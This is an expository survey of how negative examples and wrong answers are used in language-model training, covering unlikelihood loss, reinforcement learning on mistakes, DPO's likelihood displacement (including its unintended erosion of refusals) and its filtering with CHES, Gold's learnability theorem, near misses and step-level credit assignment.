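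This matters if training repeats the step. In the example where the model favours another wrong answer, two more steps lower the penalised answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.02 and then to 0.003. The right answer's probability also falls, to 0.018 and then 0.007, while the other wrong answer's rises to 0.99. Although the penalised answer's probability is only 0.02 before the last step, that step still lowers its logit by 0.98. If the loss penalised $p$, the logit would drop by 0.02.

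The modern use of negative terms in language-model training goes back to *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* by Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), who wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the word sequences they checked were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They kept the usual loss on the correct next token and added a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ on tokens that had already appeared, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the unwanted token. Training on this penalty lowers the token's logit in proportion to $p$, so the effect fades as the token becomes less likely.

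| Loss | Push on the wrong answer's logit | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.30 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ | $-(1-p)$ | −0.99 | −0.70 | −0.01 |
| $p$ | $-p(1-p)$ | −0.01 | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| $-\log(1-p)$ | $-p$ | −0.01 | −0.30 | −0.99 |

The last column matters when training on whole solutions, because a wrong solution contains many tokens that a fluent model writes with near certainty, most of them punctuation, grammar or obvious continuations. Unlikelihood training pushes hardest on these tokens, while the other two losses have little effect on them.

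### Reinforcement learning on mistakes alone

Reinforcement learning from checked answers combines positive and negative updates. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested each kind of update separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH's 7,500 training problems, sampling eight solutions to each. One version learned only from its correct solutions and another only from its incorrect ones. They also trained versions on both kinds of solution with GRPO, the standard group-based method described earlier, and with PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward.

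| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

The model that learned only from mistakes scored within a point of GRPO and PPO on MATH with a single try, although no update had directly rewarded a correct solution. With 256 tries, it matched the untrained model, and all the other trained models scored lower. The model trained only on correct solutions did worst at 256 tries and was already behind the untrained model at four. The AIME results at 256 tries are less informative because one problem is worth 3.3 points.

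Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by how training affects the solutions that were not sampled. Rewarding a correct solution lowers the logits of all the alternatives, including other correct ones, so the model ends up using only a few methods. Penalising an incorrect solution raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probability. Consistent with this, the entropy of the model trained on mistakes stayed close to that of the untrained model, while training on correct solutions lowered it quickly.

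Zhu and colleagues' two losses, one raising the chance of a correct solution and the other lowering the chance of an incorrect one, have exactly the same gradient when averaged over everything the model could write. This is because the two chances add up to 1. The difference between the trained models therefore has to come from how training approximates that average, most plausibly from the small number of samples. With eight solutions per problem, many correct methods never come up. Training on the sampled correct solutions makes these methods even less likely, whereas training against the sampled mistakes makes them more likely.

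The same reasoning shows why penalising a model's own fresh mistakes is fairly safe. Each sampled mistake gets roughly the log-probability push, which doesn't fade as the mistake becomes less likely. But a mistake with probability 0.01 appears in only about one solution in a hundred, so the average push does fade. In the example with probabilities of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65, penalising each wrong answer as often as the model gives it raises the right answer's probability from 0.050 to about 0.054. The most common mistake receives most of the penalties, and the benefit of penalising it outweighs the harm from penalising the less common one.

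The average gain is small when the right answer is rare, so this kind of training mostly helps a model that can already find it. Qwen3-4B is a clear case. It has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, and a mode in which it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in the non-thinking mode:

| Qwen3-4B on MATH | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode, no further training | 94.5 | 97.8 |
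| Non-thinking mode, incorrect solutions only | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| Non-thinking mode, GRPO | 93.9 | 98.2 |

Training the model to make wrong answers less likely raised its performance in non-thinking mode to a level it could already reach by thinking. Training on correct solutions alone brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the negative update as refining what a model knows rather than teaching it something new.

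They also tried training on both correct and wrong solutions, but giving the correct ones a tenth of the weight. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this tied with PPO for the best pass@1 on MATH, at 76.6, and kept pass@256 at 96.7. They recommend this weighting for models that start out strong, such as the Qwen family, but they tested only Qwen models.

### Preference pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO with this loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

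$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The expression in square brackets measures how much the preferred response's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since then. The setting β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference.

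DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it scales both changes by a weight that shrinks as the preferred response's lead grows. This weight is meant to keep DPO from pushing the rejected response's probability down without limit, as a log-probability penalty does, but it takes effect late. It starts at 0.5, and with β = 0.1 it falls to 0.1 only when the ratio between the two probabilities has grown about 3.5 billion times. For responses of 300 tokens, that is an average change of about 8% per token.

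Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one, without weighting the examples or using a reference model. When asked to summarise forum posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. The paper calls this baseline "unlikelihood", but it penalises $\log p$ rather than using Welleck and colleagues' $-\log(1-p)$, so the loss can fall without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

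In the DPO paper's own tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO on summaries and dialogue. These tasks have many acceptable responses, so it matters little which acceptable response becomes more likely.

### A teacher's wrong traces

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, a paper published at ACL, trained a small model on a larger "teacher" model's wrong traces as well as its correct ones, with a method called Reinforcement Distillation. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on 78,000 correct traces. They then trained it on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect trace for the same problem, using the loss

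$$L = -\frac{\log p(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log p(y^-\mid x)}{|y^-|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a trace. With α = 0 this is ordinary SFT on the correct traces, and with α = 1 it gives both sides equal weight. The loss has no reference model and no shrinking weight, so it looks like the recipe that made Rafailov and colleagues' model repeat "when".

With α = 1 and a high learning rate, which makes each training update larger, accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the MATH test, rose to about 80.8% and then collapsed. The correct and incorrect traces both became less probable. With α = 0.8 and the same learning rate, the model learned just as fast and didn't collapse. A plausible reason is that the two traces share many steps. When α = 1, the two updates on a shared step have equal weight and roughly cancel, so a small imbalance can lower the step's probability.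 When α = 0.8, the combined update still raises it slightly.

Xu and colleagues compared the loss with DPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, after tuning all of them:

| Second stage | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (3 epochs of SFT) | 76.7 | 41.9 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 47.2 |
| SimPO | 81.1 | 47.2 |
| α = 1, lower learning rate | 81.7 | 47.7 |
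| α = 0.8 | 81.7 | 48.3 |

The differences between the methods are small given standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points on the averages, but the gain of more than 5 points over the starting model is much clearer. Some of that gain could come from extra training on correct traces, since the starting model had not yet reached its limit. But when Xu and colleagues started from a model trained for 5 epochs, by which time SFT had levelled off, the second stage still raised the average from 45.8 to 49.5. The final model scored 83.1% on MATH-500, against 83.2% for DeepSeek's own model of the same size, which was trained on 800,000 examples. Lower values of α gave worse peak results, which also suggests that the negative traces contributed to the gain.

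DPO showed a similar trade-off between learning and stability. In the tuning experiments, the best run with β = 0.001, which barely holds the model to its reference, reached about 82.3% on MATH-500, compared with 81.2% for β = 0.01. But runs with β = 0.001 collapsed more easily.

Xu and colleagues counted a trace as incorrect unless both an answer-checking program and a language model accepted it, so some of the negatives are probably correct solutions that one checker wrongly rejected. Imitating such solutions does no harm, as the previous section showed, but a negative gradient makes the model less likely to produce them.

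### Mistakes that have gone stale

A teacher's traces are off-policy, meaning that the current version of the model being trained didn't write them. A model's own solutions also become off-policy once training has changed the model. The argument that negative updates are safe doesn't hold for off-policy data. Training keeps penalising a stored mistake however rarely the model would now make it, because the mistake is read from a file rather than sampled from the current model.

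GRPO and PPO normally guard against this by clipping. They compare a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and stop penalising it when the ratio drops below a limit. With a typical limit of 0.8, a token that started at 0.30 gets no further penalty from that solution once it falls below 0.24. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examines relaxing this limit to get more use out of old solutions. Updates then keep suppressing the same mistakes, and training collapses after the tokens in them have become much less likely than when the model wrote them. The paper's method uses such tokens as a warning sign and masks the updates that would do further damage.

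Wrong answers can also dominate training through their volume. *BAPO* (2025) reports that they supplied most of the tokens and most of the loss, because a model fails often early in training and writes more on hard problems. It adjusts the clipping limits during training so that correct solutions keep enough influence.

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) drops the negative updates altogether. This helped most where the usual methods collapsed, and gave about the same results where they were stable. It seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on correct solutions alone works worst when the model gets many tries. The two results are compatible if training against recent mistakes helps and training against old ones does harm, but nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying only the age of the mistakes.

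Using fresh wrong answers may not be enough to prevent the squeezing effect, though. *SPS* (2026) finds it in ordinary reinforcement learning too. A wrong solution can contain a token that was unlikely when the model chose it. Penalising that token hardly changes its probability, but moves probability to the most likely token in that position and makes the model's solutions less varied. Zhu and colleagues saw no loss of variety when they trained on mistakes alone, so the effect was probably weak in their runs.

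### Penalising what a careless model would write

In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply a negative gradient without knowing which answers are wrong. The model solves a problem, then writes an instruction meant to make it reason badly on that problem, for instance by acting as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of each token in the solution with and without the instruction. The loss penalizes a token only if the instruction made it more likely. If a token's probability is 0.2 normally and 0.5 under the instruction, its weight $G$ is 0.3.

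This weighting deals with the problem of grammar and punctuation, because a comma is about equally likely in careful and careless reasoning. Pei and colleagues add a second safeguard by passing the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid, which turns it into

$$\frac{G}{2-p}$$

The push on the token's logit is then $G\,p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$, which approaches zero when the token's probability $p$ is near 0 or 1. Another term keeps the model close to its frozen copy. Without that term, training broke down after about 120 steps.

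Training three Qwen3 models on the MATH problems without using the answers raised their average scores on seven maths benchmarks by 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for the 4-billion one and 6.0 for the 8-billion one. A common alternative, training the model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen the correct solution, raised the average by no more than 1.1 points at any size. Most of the improvement came on hard problems. The 4-billion model went from 23.8% to 35.8% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 71.2% to 73.1% on MATH-500. It also used about twice as many words such as "Wait", which signal that a model is reconsidering.

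Pei and colleagues' method remained competitive when they replaced the careless-reasoner instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, which raises doubts about why it works. Such articles can't point to the flaws in a particular solution, so the model may be learning something more general, such as not rushing to a conclusion, rather than learning to avoid specific errors. The main results are also for Qwen3's non-thinking mode, where Zhu and colleagues had already found a lot of unused ability, though Pei and colleagues report gains in thinking mode as well.

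### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". Several groups had already noticed it and attributed it to long responses, large datasets or models that were too small. Razin and colleagues showed that it happens even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-word answers.

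In the experiment, models were asked whether they agreed with a statement, then trained with DPO to prefer one word to another. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, and some of the words whose probability rose.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (with a space before it), Yes |
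| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, Yes (with a space before it) |

Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to another spelling of the preferred word, as it did when Llama was trained to prefer Yes to No. But when the preferred and rejected words meant nearly the same thing, much of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning. For example, a model trained to prefer No to Never became more likely to answer Yes.

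This can happen because each training step changes the logit of every word. A language model computes a word's logit as the dot product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and a fixed-length vector for that word. A DPO step moves the hidden vector towards the vector for No and away from the vector for Never, which also changes the logit of Yes. If the step only raised the logit of No and lowered that of Never, the probability of No would always rise.

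Suppose the words have two-dimensional vectors, (2, 0) for Yes, (−2, 0) for No and (−3, 1) for Never, where the first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. A training step moves the hidden vector in the direction of No minus Never, which is (1, −1). The dot product of (1, −1) with each word's vector gives the change in that word's score, which is +2 for Yes, −2 for No and −4 for Never. Half a step changes their probabilities from 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10 to about 0.29, 0.68 and 0.03. No has become more likely relative to Never, as the loss requires. But Never is a stronger form of disagreement than No, so moving away from it has also moved the model towards agreement.

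Training a model with DPO to prefer refusals can make it refuse harmful requests much less often. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. For each request in the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench, they had the model write two responses and marked a refusal as better than a harmful answer. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a general-purpose scoring model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

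For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much like favouring "No" over "Never", and the freed probability went to harmful answers. In most of these pairs, the rejected response was good behaviour that had been ranked second, not a wrong example.

### Finding the harmful pairs

From their analysis, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

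$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\; \sum_k h_k^- \Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h_k^+\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k^+$ and $h_k^-$ are the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the *k*-th token of the preferred and the rejected response. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The score is therefore high when the model represents the rejected response much like the preferred one. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training.

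To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred responses lost more probability the higher the score was, and gained probability when it was low. Similarity of wording, which earlier work had suggested as the cause, didn't predict displacement, and neither did similarity of the final hidden vectors. CHES tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because the sum then contains more vectors, so for filtering they used a version that corrects for length.

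Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term on the preferred response also raised them, but by less. However, the filter has to discard most of the data, because refusal rates fell again when it kept more than 15% of the pairs. The pairs with high scores were mostly those with two refusals or two harmful answers, so a developer could probably get some of the benefit by pairing each refusal with a harmful answer. CHES is more useful where responses don't fall into such obvious categories.

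### Displacement in mathematical reasoning

Displacement is a particular risk in maths. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at maths and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such a problem are correct. If a correct solution loses probability, most of the responses that could gain that probability are wrong.

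In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report that GRPO has a milder form of the problem. They tested small models on one question at a time, applying a single update, measuring how much the likelihood of the correct solutions changed, and resetting the model before the next question. For some questions, the correct solutions became barely more likely, or even less likely. Removing the negative updates often made the increase several times larger.

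The questions with the smallest gains tended to have incorrect solutions that were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. The solution about the rolls that ends in 8 shows why. With two correct solutions out of eight, the weights are again about +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight begin with "Three quarters of 48 is 36", the weights on that step add up to zero, and the model learns nothing about it. If one of the correct solutions starts differently, the total is 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about −1.7, and training makes this correct step less likely.

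Dropping incorrect solutions from training lowered a maths model's score by 1.3% on average. Deng and colleagues kept them but reduced the penalty on the tokens that most affect correct solutions. This consistently improved results on maths benchmarks for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

The problem becomes worse in models that use search engines. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a partly overlapping team trained such models to answer factual questions. The probability of correct responses stayed flat at first, then fell slowly from about step 60, while the rewards kept rising. After about step 120 it dropped sharply and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the incorrect attempts began with a search query that found the same documents as a correct attempt, and training penalised these good queries along with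 the wrong answers. As the responses became less likely, the penalties affected them more strongly and made them even less likely.

The team's remedy adds a penalty only when a response's probability drops, and only on the tokens that caused the drop. It prevented the collapse and raised average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with plain GRPO, by 37% for models with 7 billion parameters and 45% for those with 3 billion. Some of that gain probably comes from being able to train for longer.

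Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's implicit reward, which compares a response's probability with that under the reference model. The paper argues that this reward isn't normalised and so doesn't properly account for responses missing from the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks at the term that keeps a model close to its reference. It proves that this term must meet a certain condition to prevent displacement, but not that meeting the condition is enough. A loss built to meet it reduced displacement in tests, which mainly used one model and one dataset. These explanations don't rule out Razin and colleagues' account. The similarity between the responses in a pair may determine which pairs do the most damage, while the form of the loss may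 determine whether anything stops the preferred response from becoming less likely.

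## Which wrong answers teach the most

Wrong answers differ in how much a model can learn from them, even though a penalty works in much the same way whether the answer is nonsense or a single slip away from being right. Some wrong answers can be used to rule out mistakes that no number of right answers would rule out. Penalizing an answer the model would never have written anyway teaches it little.

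### What right answers leave open

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that correct examples alone are sometimes not enough to learn from, however many there are. Gold treated languages as sets of allowed sentences, but his argument works for sets of anything.

A learner must identify a hidden set of whole numbers. It knows that the set contains either all the numbers from 1 upwards or the numbers from 1 up to some limit. A teacher reads out members of the set in any order, possibly with repeats, and eventually reads out every member. After each number, the learner guesses the set. To succeed, it must eventually settle on the right guess and never change it, for every possible set and every order.

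Suppose the teacher has read out 3, 1, 5, 2, 5 and 4. A cautious learner guesses 1 to 5, the smallest set that fits. This works whenever there is a limit, because the largest number eventually turns up. But if there is no limit, the cautious learner keeps raising its guess forever. A bolder learner might guess "all the numbers". If the limit is actually 5, nothing the teacher reads out will correct this guess, because every number in the smaller set is also in the larger one.

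Cleverer strategies fail too. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes how a teacher could defeat any learner. The teacher repeats 1 until the learner guesses "only 1", then repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses "1 to 2", and so on. If the learner changes its guess to match every time, the teacher ends up reading out all the numbers and the learner never settles on an answer. If the learner stops doing so at some stage, the teacher keeps repeating the same numbers forever, and the learner has failed on a set that has a largest number.

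Negative examples solve the problem. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, the learner can guess the infinite set until it sees a negative example, after which only finite sets remain possible. In the number game, it guesses "all the numbers" until the teacher says that some number, say 6, is not in the set. From then on it guesses the numbers from 1 to the largest member it has heard. A negative example can show a learner directly that its guess is too broad, whereas positive examples can do this only for guesses that are too narrow.

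Johnson warns against reading too much into the theorem. It requires a learner to succeed on every possible order of examples, including ones designed to mislead, and to find the exact set when something close would usually do. He compares its relevance to children learning to talk with that of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to calculators, which work fine in normal use despite it. The same caution applies to language models. Gold's result identifies what information right examples lack, but it doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text will perform much worse without that information.

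### Why a hallucination detector needs false statements

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) apply Gold's framework to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. A detector isn't told which world is the actual one, but it receives statements that are true in that world, one at a time. It can also check whether a given statement holds in a given world and whether the language model would produce it. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

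The paper proves that a detector can do this exactly when it could also identify the actual world, which is Gold's problem again. One half of the proof is simple, because a detector that has identified the world can search the model's statements for one that is false there.

The other half uses a working detector to find the actual world. It treats each candidate world as a language model that produces every statement true in that world. If a candidate omits something that is actually true, that statement eventually appears and rules the candidate out. If a candidate includes everything that is true but also some falsehoods, the detector eventually flags it as hallucinating. The first candidate on the list to pass both tests is the actual world.

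If the detector also receives a list of false statements, labelled as false, it can always succeed. It only has to check whether the model would produce any of them, because any false statement the model produces will eventually appear on the list.

The need for wrong examples depends on which possibilities the learner has to tell apart, and a pretrained language model may already have ruled out many of them. One of the paper's examples shows this dependence, although the paper gets the example wrong. The possible "worlds" are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A learner that always guesses "multiples of the smallest number so far" will end up right without any negative examples. If the world is the multiples of 7, for instance, the guess is correct once 7 appears. Karbasi and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they state that no detector exists for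 this collection, though their theorem still holds.

Karbasi and colleagues also see their result as support for training on human feedback, but that support is limited. The proof assumes that every label is correct, that the detector has unlimited time, and that the list of examples eventually covers every false statement. They leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it could cope with some wrong labels. The result is also about detecting falsehoods rather than avoiding them. They cite an earlier theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, which shows that an algorithm can learn to generate new valid statements from valid ones alone, for any list of infinite sets.

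### Near misses

In these proofs, it doesn't matter which wrong examples come first, because the learner can wait as long as it likes, but the choice matters a great deal when the supply is limited. Suppose the learner knows that the hidden set runs from 1 up to some limit, and has already heard the numbers 1 to 5. Hearing that 6 is not in the set tells it that the limit is 5, while hearing that 1,000 is not in the set still leaves 995 possible limits.

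Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, made this idea the basis of a learning program in 1970. *Lecture 15* of an MIT course (Winston, 2010) explains it with toy blocks. The teacher first shows the program an arch, with two upright blocks and a third lying across them. The teacher then shows it a similar arrangement in which the uprights no longer support the third block, and labels this one as not an arch. The program describes each scene as a network of relations and compares the two. They differ only in the missing support, so the program infers that the uprights *must* support the top. From a second non-arch, in which the uprights touch, it learns that they *must not* touch.

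Winston called these scenes near misses. He tells his students that near misses always make a description more specific, while real examples always make it more general. For instance, an arch with a red top teaches the program that the top doesn't have to be white, and an arch with a wedge on top teaches it that the top doesn't have to be a brick.

A near miss is informative because it differs from an arch in only one way. If the near miss had also had a blue top and a third upright, the program couldn't have determined which difference disqualified it. What counts as one difference depends on how the learner describes the scene. Winston's program ignored the blocks' height and material, so two scenes that looked different to a person could be identical to the program.

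The program drew a definite rule from each scene, whereas a training step shifts a huge number of a language model's weights slightly and doesn't isolate the relevant difference. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether near misses are also the best wrong examples for language models.

### Subtracting a model of wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on questions with right answers and another copy on questions with wrong answers. Both copies learned by ordinary imitation, with no negative gradient. To answer a new question *q*, they scored each option *a* by the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

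$$\text{score}(a) = \log p^{+}(a \mid q) - \log p^{-}(a \mid q)$$

Here $p^{+}$ comes from the model trained on right answers and $p^{-}$ from the one trained on wrong answers. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which gives the combined system its name, Likra.

One of the questions asks which substance is a compound. The right answer is table salt, but salt water, a mixture, is a tempting wrong answer. To use invented figures, suppose the first model gives salt water a probability of 0.30 and table salt 0.25, while the second gives them 0.40 and 0.10. The first model alone would pick salt water. Dividing the first model's probabilities by the second's gives 0.75 for salt water and 2.5 for table salt, so the two models together pick table salt, which has the higher ratio.

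The main tests used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Trained on right answers | With the wrong-answer model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
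| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Most of the improvement came suddenly. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight more training updates but added nearly 15 points to Mistral-7B's score on ARC. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. The learning curve looked much the same when Hamdan and Yuret used the original model in place of the one trained on right answers, so the right answers were hardly necessary.

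They also compared three kinds of wrong answer. Wrong options from the same question worked best, as Winston's idea would predict. Endings from HellaSwag, such as "is playing the piano" as an answer to the compounds question, still raised accuracy to about 70%. That increase is roughly a quarter of what the wrong-answer model gained over training on right answers alone.

A model can hardly learn much about compounds from "is playing the piano", so this part of the gain probably comes from the scoring. When questions and answers are paired at random, the question doesn't help predict the answer, so the negative model learns to ignore the question and predict how common a piece of text is in general. Subtracting the negative model's score removes the advantage that common phrases have over rare ones. The result roughly measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, which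 is a better guide to the right option than the raw probability.

### What the wrong-answer model learned

Hamdan and Yuret argue that the model had already learned most of the answers in pretraining. A few hundred wrong answers can't supply the facts for a different set of questions, so they must have helped the model use what it had already learned. Their evidence is that the negative model gave right answers to test questions a lower probability as training went on, even though its fine-tuning data contained no right answers, while training on right answers barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones.

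But the negative model may have learned only how wrong options are written. Exam writers have to invent several false answers for every true one, and the false ones may differ in tone, length or detail. The difference is built into HellaSwag, where a language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones. A model could score very well by recognising machine-written endings, without understanding the descriptions, so the 96.3% result is weak evidence of understanding.

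For ARC, the experiment with different kinds of wrong answer partly tests whether style alone explains the effect. Wrong options taken from other ARC questions have the same style as the question's own wrong options, so they should have worked equally well if only style mattered, but they worked less well. However, wrong options may also be recognisable by their relation to the question, such as repeating a word from it, and the negative model could only have learned this from options that belonged to the question. A cleaner test would use answers that are each right for some questions and wrong for equally many others, so that their wording doesn't reveal whether they are wrong.

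The experiments also cover only multiple choice, where the model has to rank the right answer first among those it is given. In open-ended writing, it has to produce the right answer itself. Hamdan and Yuret note that their two-model system can't easily generate text, and suggest using it to evaluate answers instead.

### Finding the step to blame

A wrong answer of two words is simply wrong, but a wrong solution to a maths problem usually starts well. A near miss in Winston's sense would isolate the point where it went off course. Setlur and colleagues look for this point by tracking the model's chance of success. They cut a solution off after each step, have the model finish it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If $Q_i$ is the success rate after step *i*, the advantage of that step is

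$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

A step's advantage is positive if the step makes success more likely and negative if it makes success less likely. Here is a new attempt, with invented success rates, at the problem of the baker who sells three quarters of 48 rolls and then 5 more.

| Step | Success rate after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| (Before the first step) | 0.60 | |
| Three quarters of 48 is 36. | 0.80 | +0.20 |
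| So 36 rolls are left. | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 36 − 5 = 31. | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second step confuses the rolls sold with the rolls left. The third step is correct arithmetic and does no further harm, since the solution had already failed. Setlur and colleagues call the second step the "first pit", the first step from which the model can't be expected to recover. In practice, they pick the first step with the lowest estimated success rate.

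Their actual measure is more lenient than a simple success rate, because a point in the solution counts as a success if at least one of five continuations is right. A step from which the model succeeds 20% of the time gets a score of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. This makes the estimates less noisy, and only steps from which the model almost never recovers get a very low score.

The next stage is to build preference pairs around such steps, ideally with two responses that share the same opening and differ only in the next step. For example, both might begin "Three quarters of 48 is 36", and then one continues "So 12 rolls are left" and the other "So 36 rolls are left". DPO depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the shared opening cancels out exactly and only the choice between 12 and 36 affects the loss.

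Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on pairs of this kind, drawn in the right proportions, has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that gives each step the weight

$$w_i = e^{A_i/\beta}$$

At any point in a solution, the optimum multiplies the original probability of each possible next step by its weight, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that after the first step in the table, the model writes the right second step 80% of the time and always succeeds from there. The other 20% of the time, it writes the wrong step and never recovers. The advantages of the right and wrong steps are +0.2 and −0.8, respectively. With β = 0.5, their weights are 1.49 and 0.20, and the probability of the right step rises from 0.80 to 0.97. If all the possible next steps are equally likely to lead to success, their probabilities don't change.

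The experiments mostly used a simpler version, in which the preferred response is a complete correct solution and the rejected one is a wrong solution cut off just after the pit. Because of the cut, training doesn't penalize the correct subtraction that came afterwards, but it can still make the correct first step less likely if the preferred solution starts differently.

### How much the eightfold gain is worth

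Setlur and colleagues applied this method to two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2, on GSM8K and MATH. Training on pairs built at the pit worked as well as SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems, while training on the model's own correct solutions had worked only as well as SFT on twice as many.

An eightfold gain in data produces only a modest gain in accuracy, because SFT improves slowly as the data grows. The researchers estimate that the error rate falls in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where *D* is the number of synthetic problems. At those rates, eight times as much data reduces the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. A model that got 60% of the MATH problems wrong would then get about 54% wrong. The eightfold figure also leaves out the computing power needed to complete each wrong solution repeatedly from every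 step.

Standard DPO on randomly paired correct and incorrect solutions brought no improvement over the starting model, and results got worse as the number of problems grew. Adjusting β reduced the decline but couldn't prevent it entirely. The likely reason is that the two solutions in a random pair differ in many ways at once. Training favours every step of the correct solution, including useless ones, and penalises every step of the incorrect one, including sound ones. After training, standard DPO had raised success rates only at irrelevant steps, while pairs built at the pit had raised them at every step.

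Setlur and colleagues also tried a rule from earlier work, which pairs each correct solution with the incorrect one whose wording differs most from it. This worked somewhat better than random pairing but not as well as using the pit. Wording is a poor guide because two solutions can express the same idea in entirely different words, or differ only in a single digit that makes one of them wrong.

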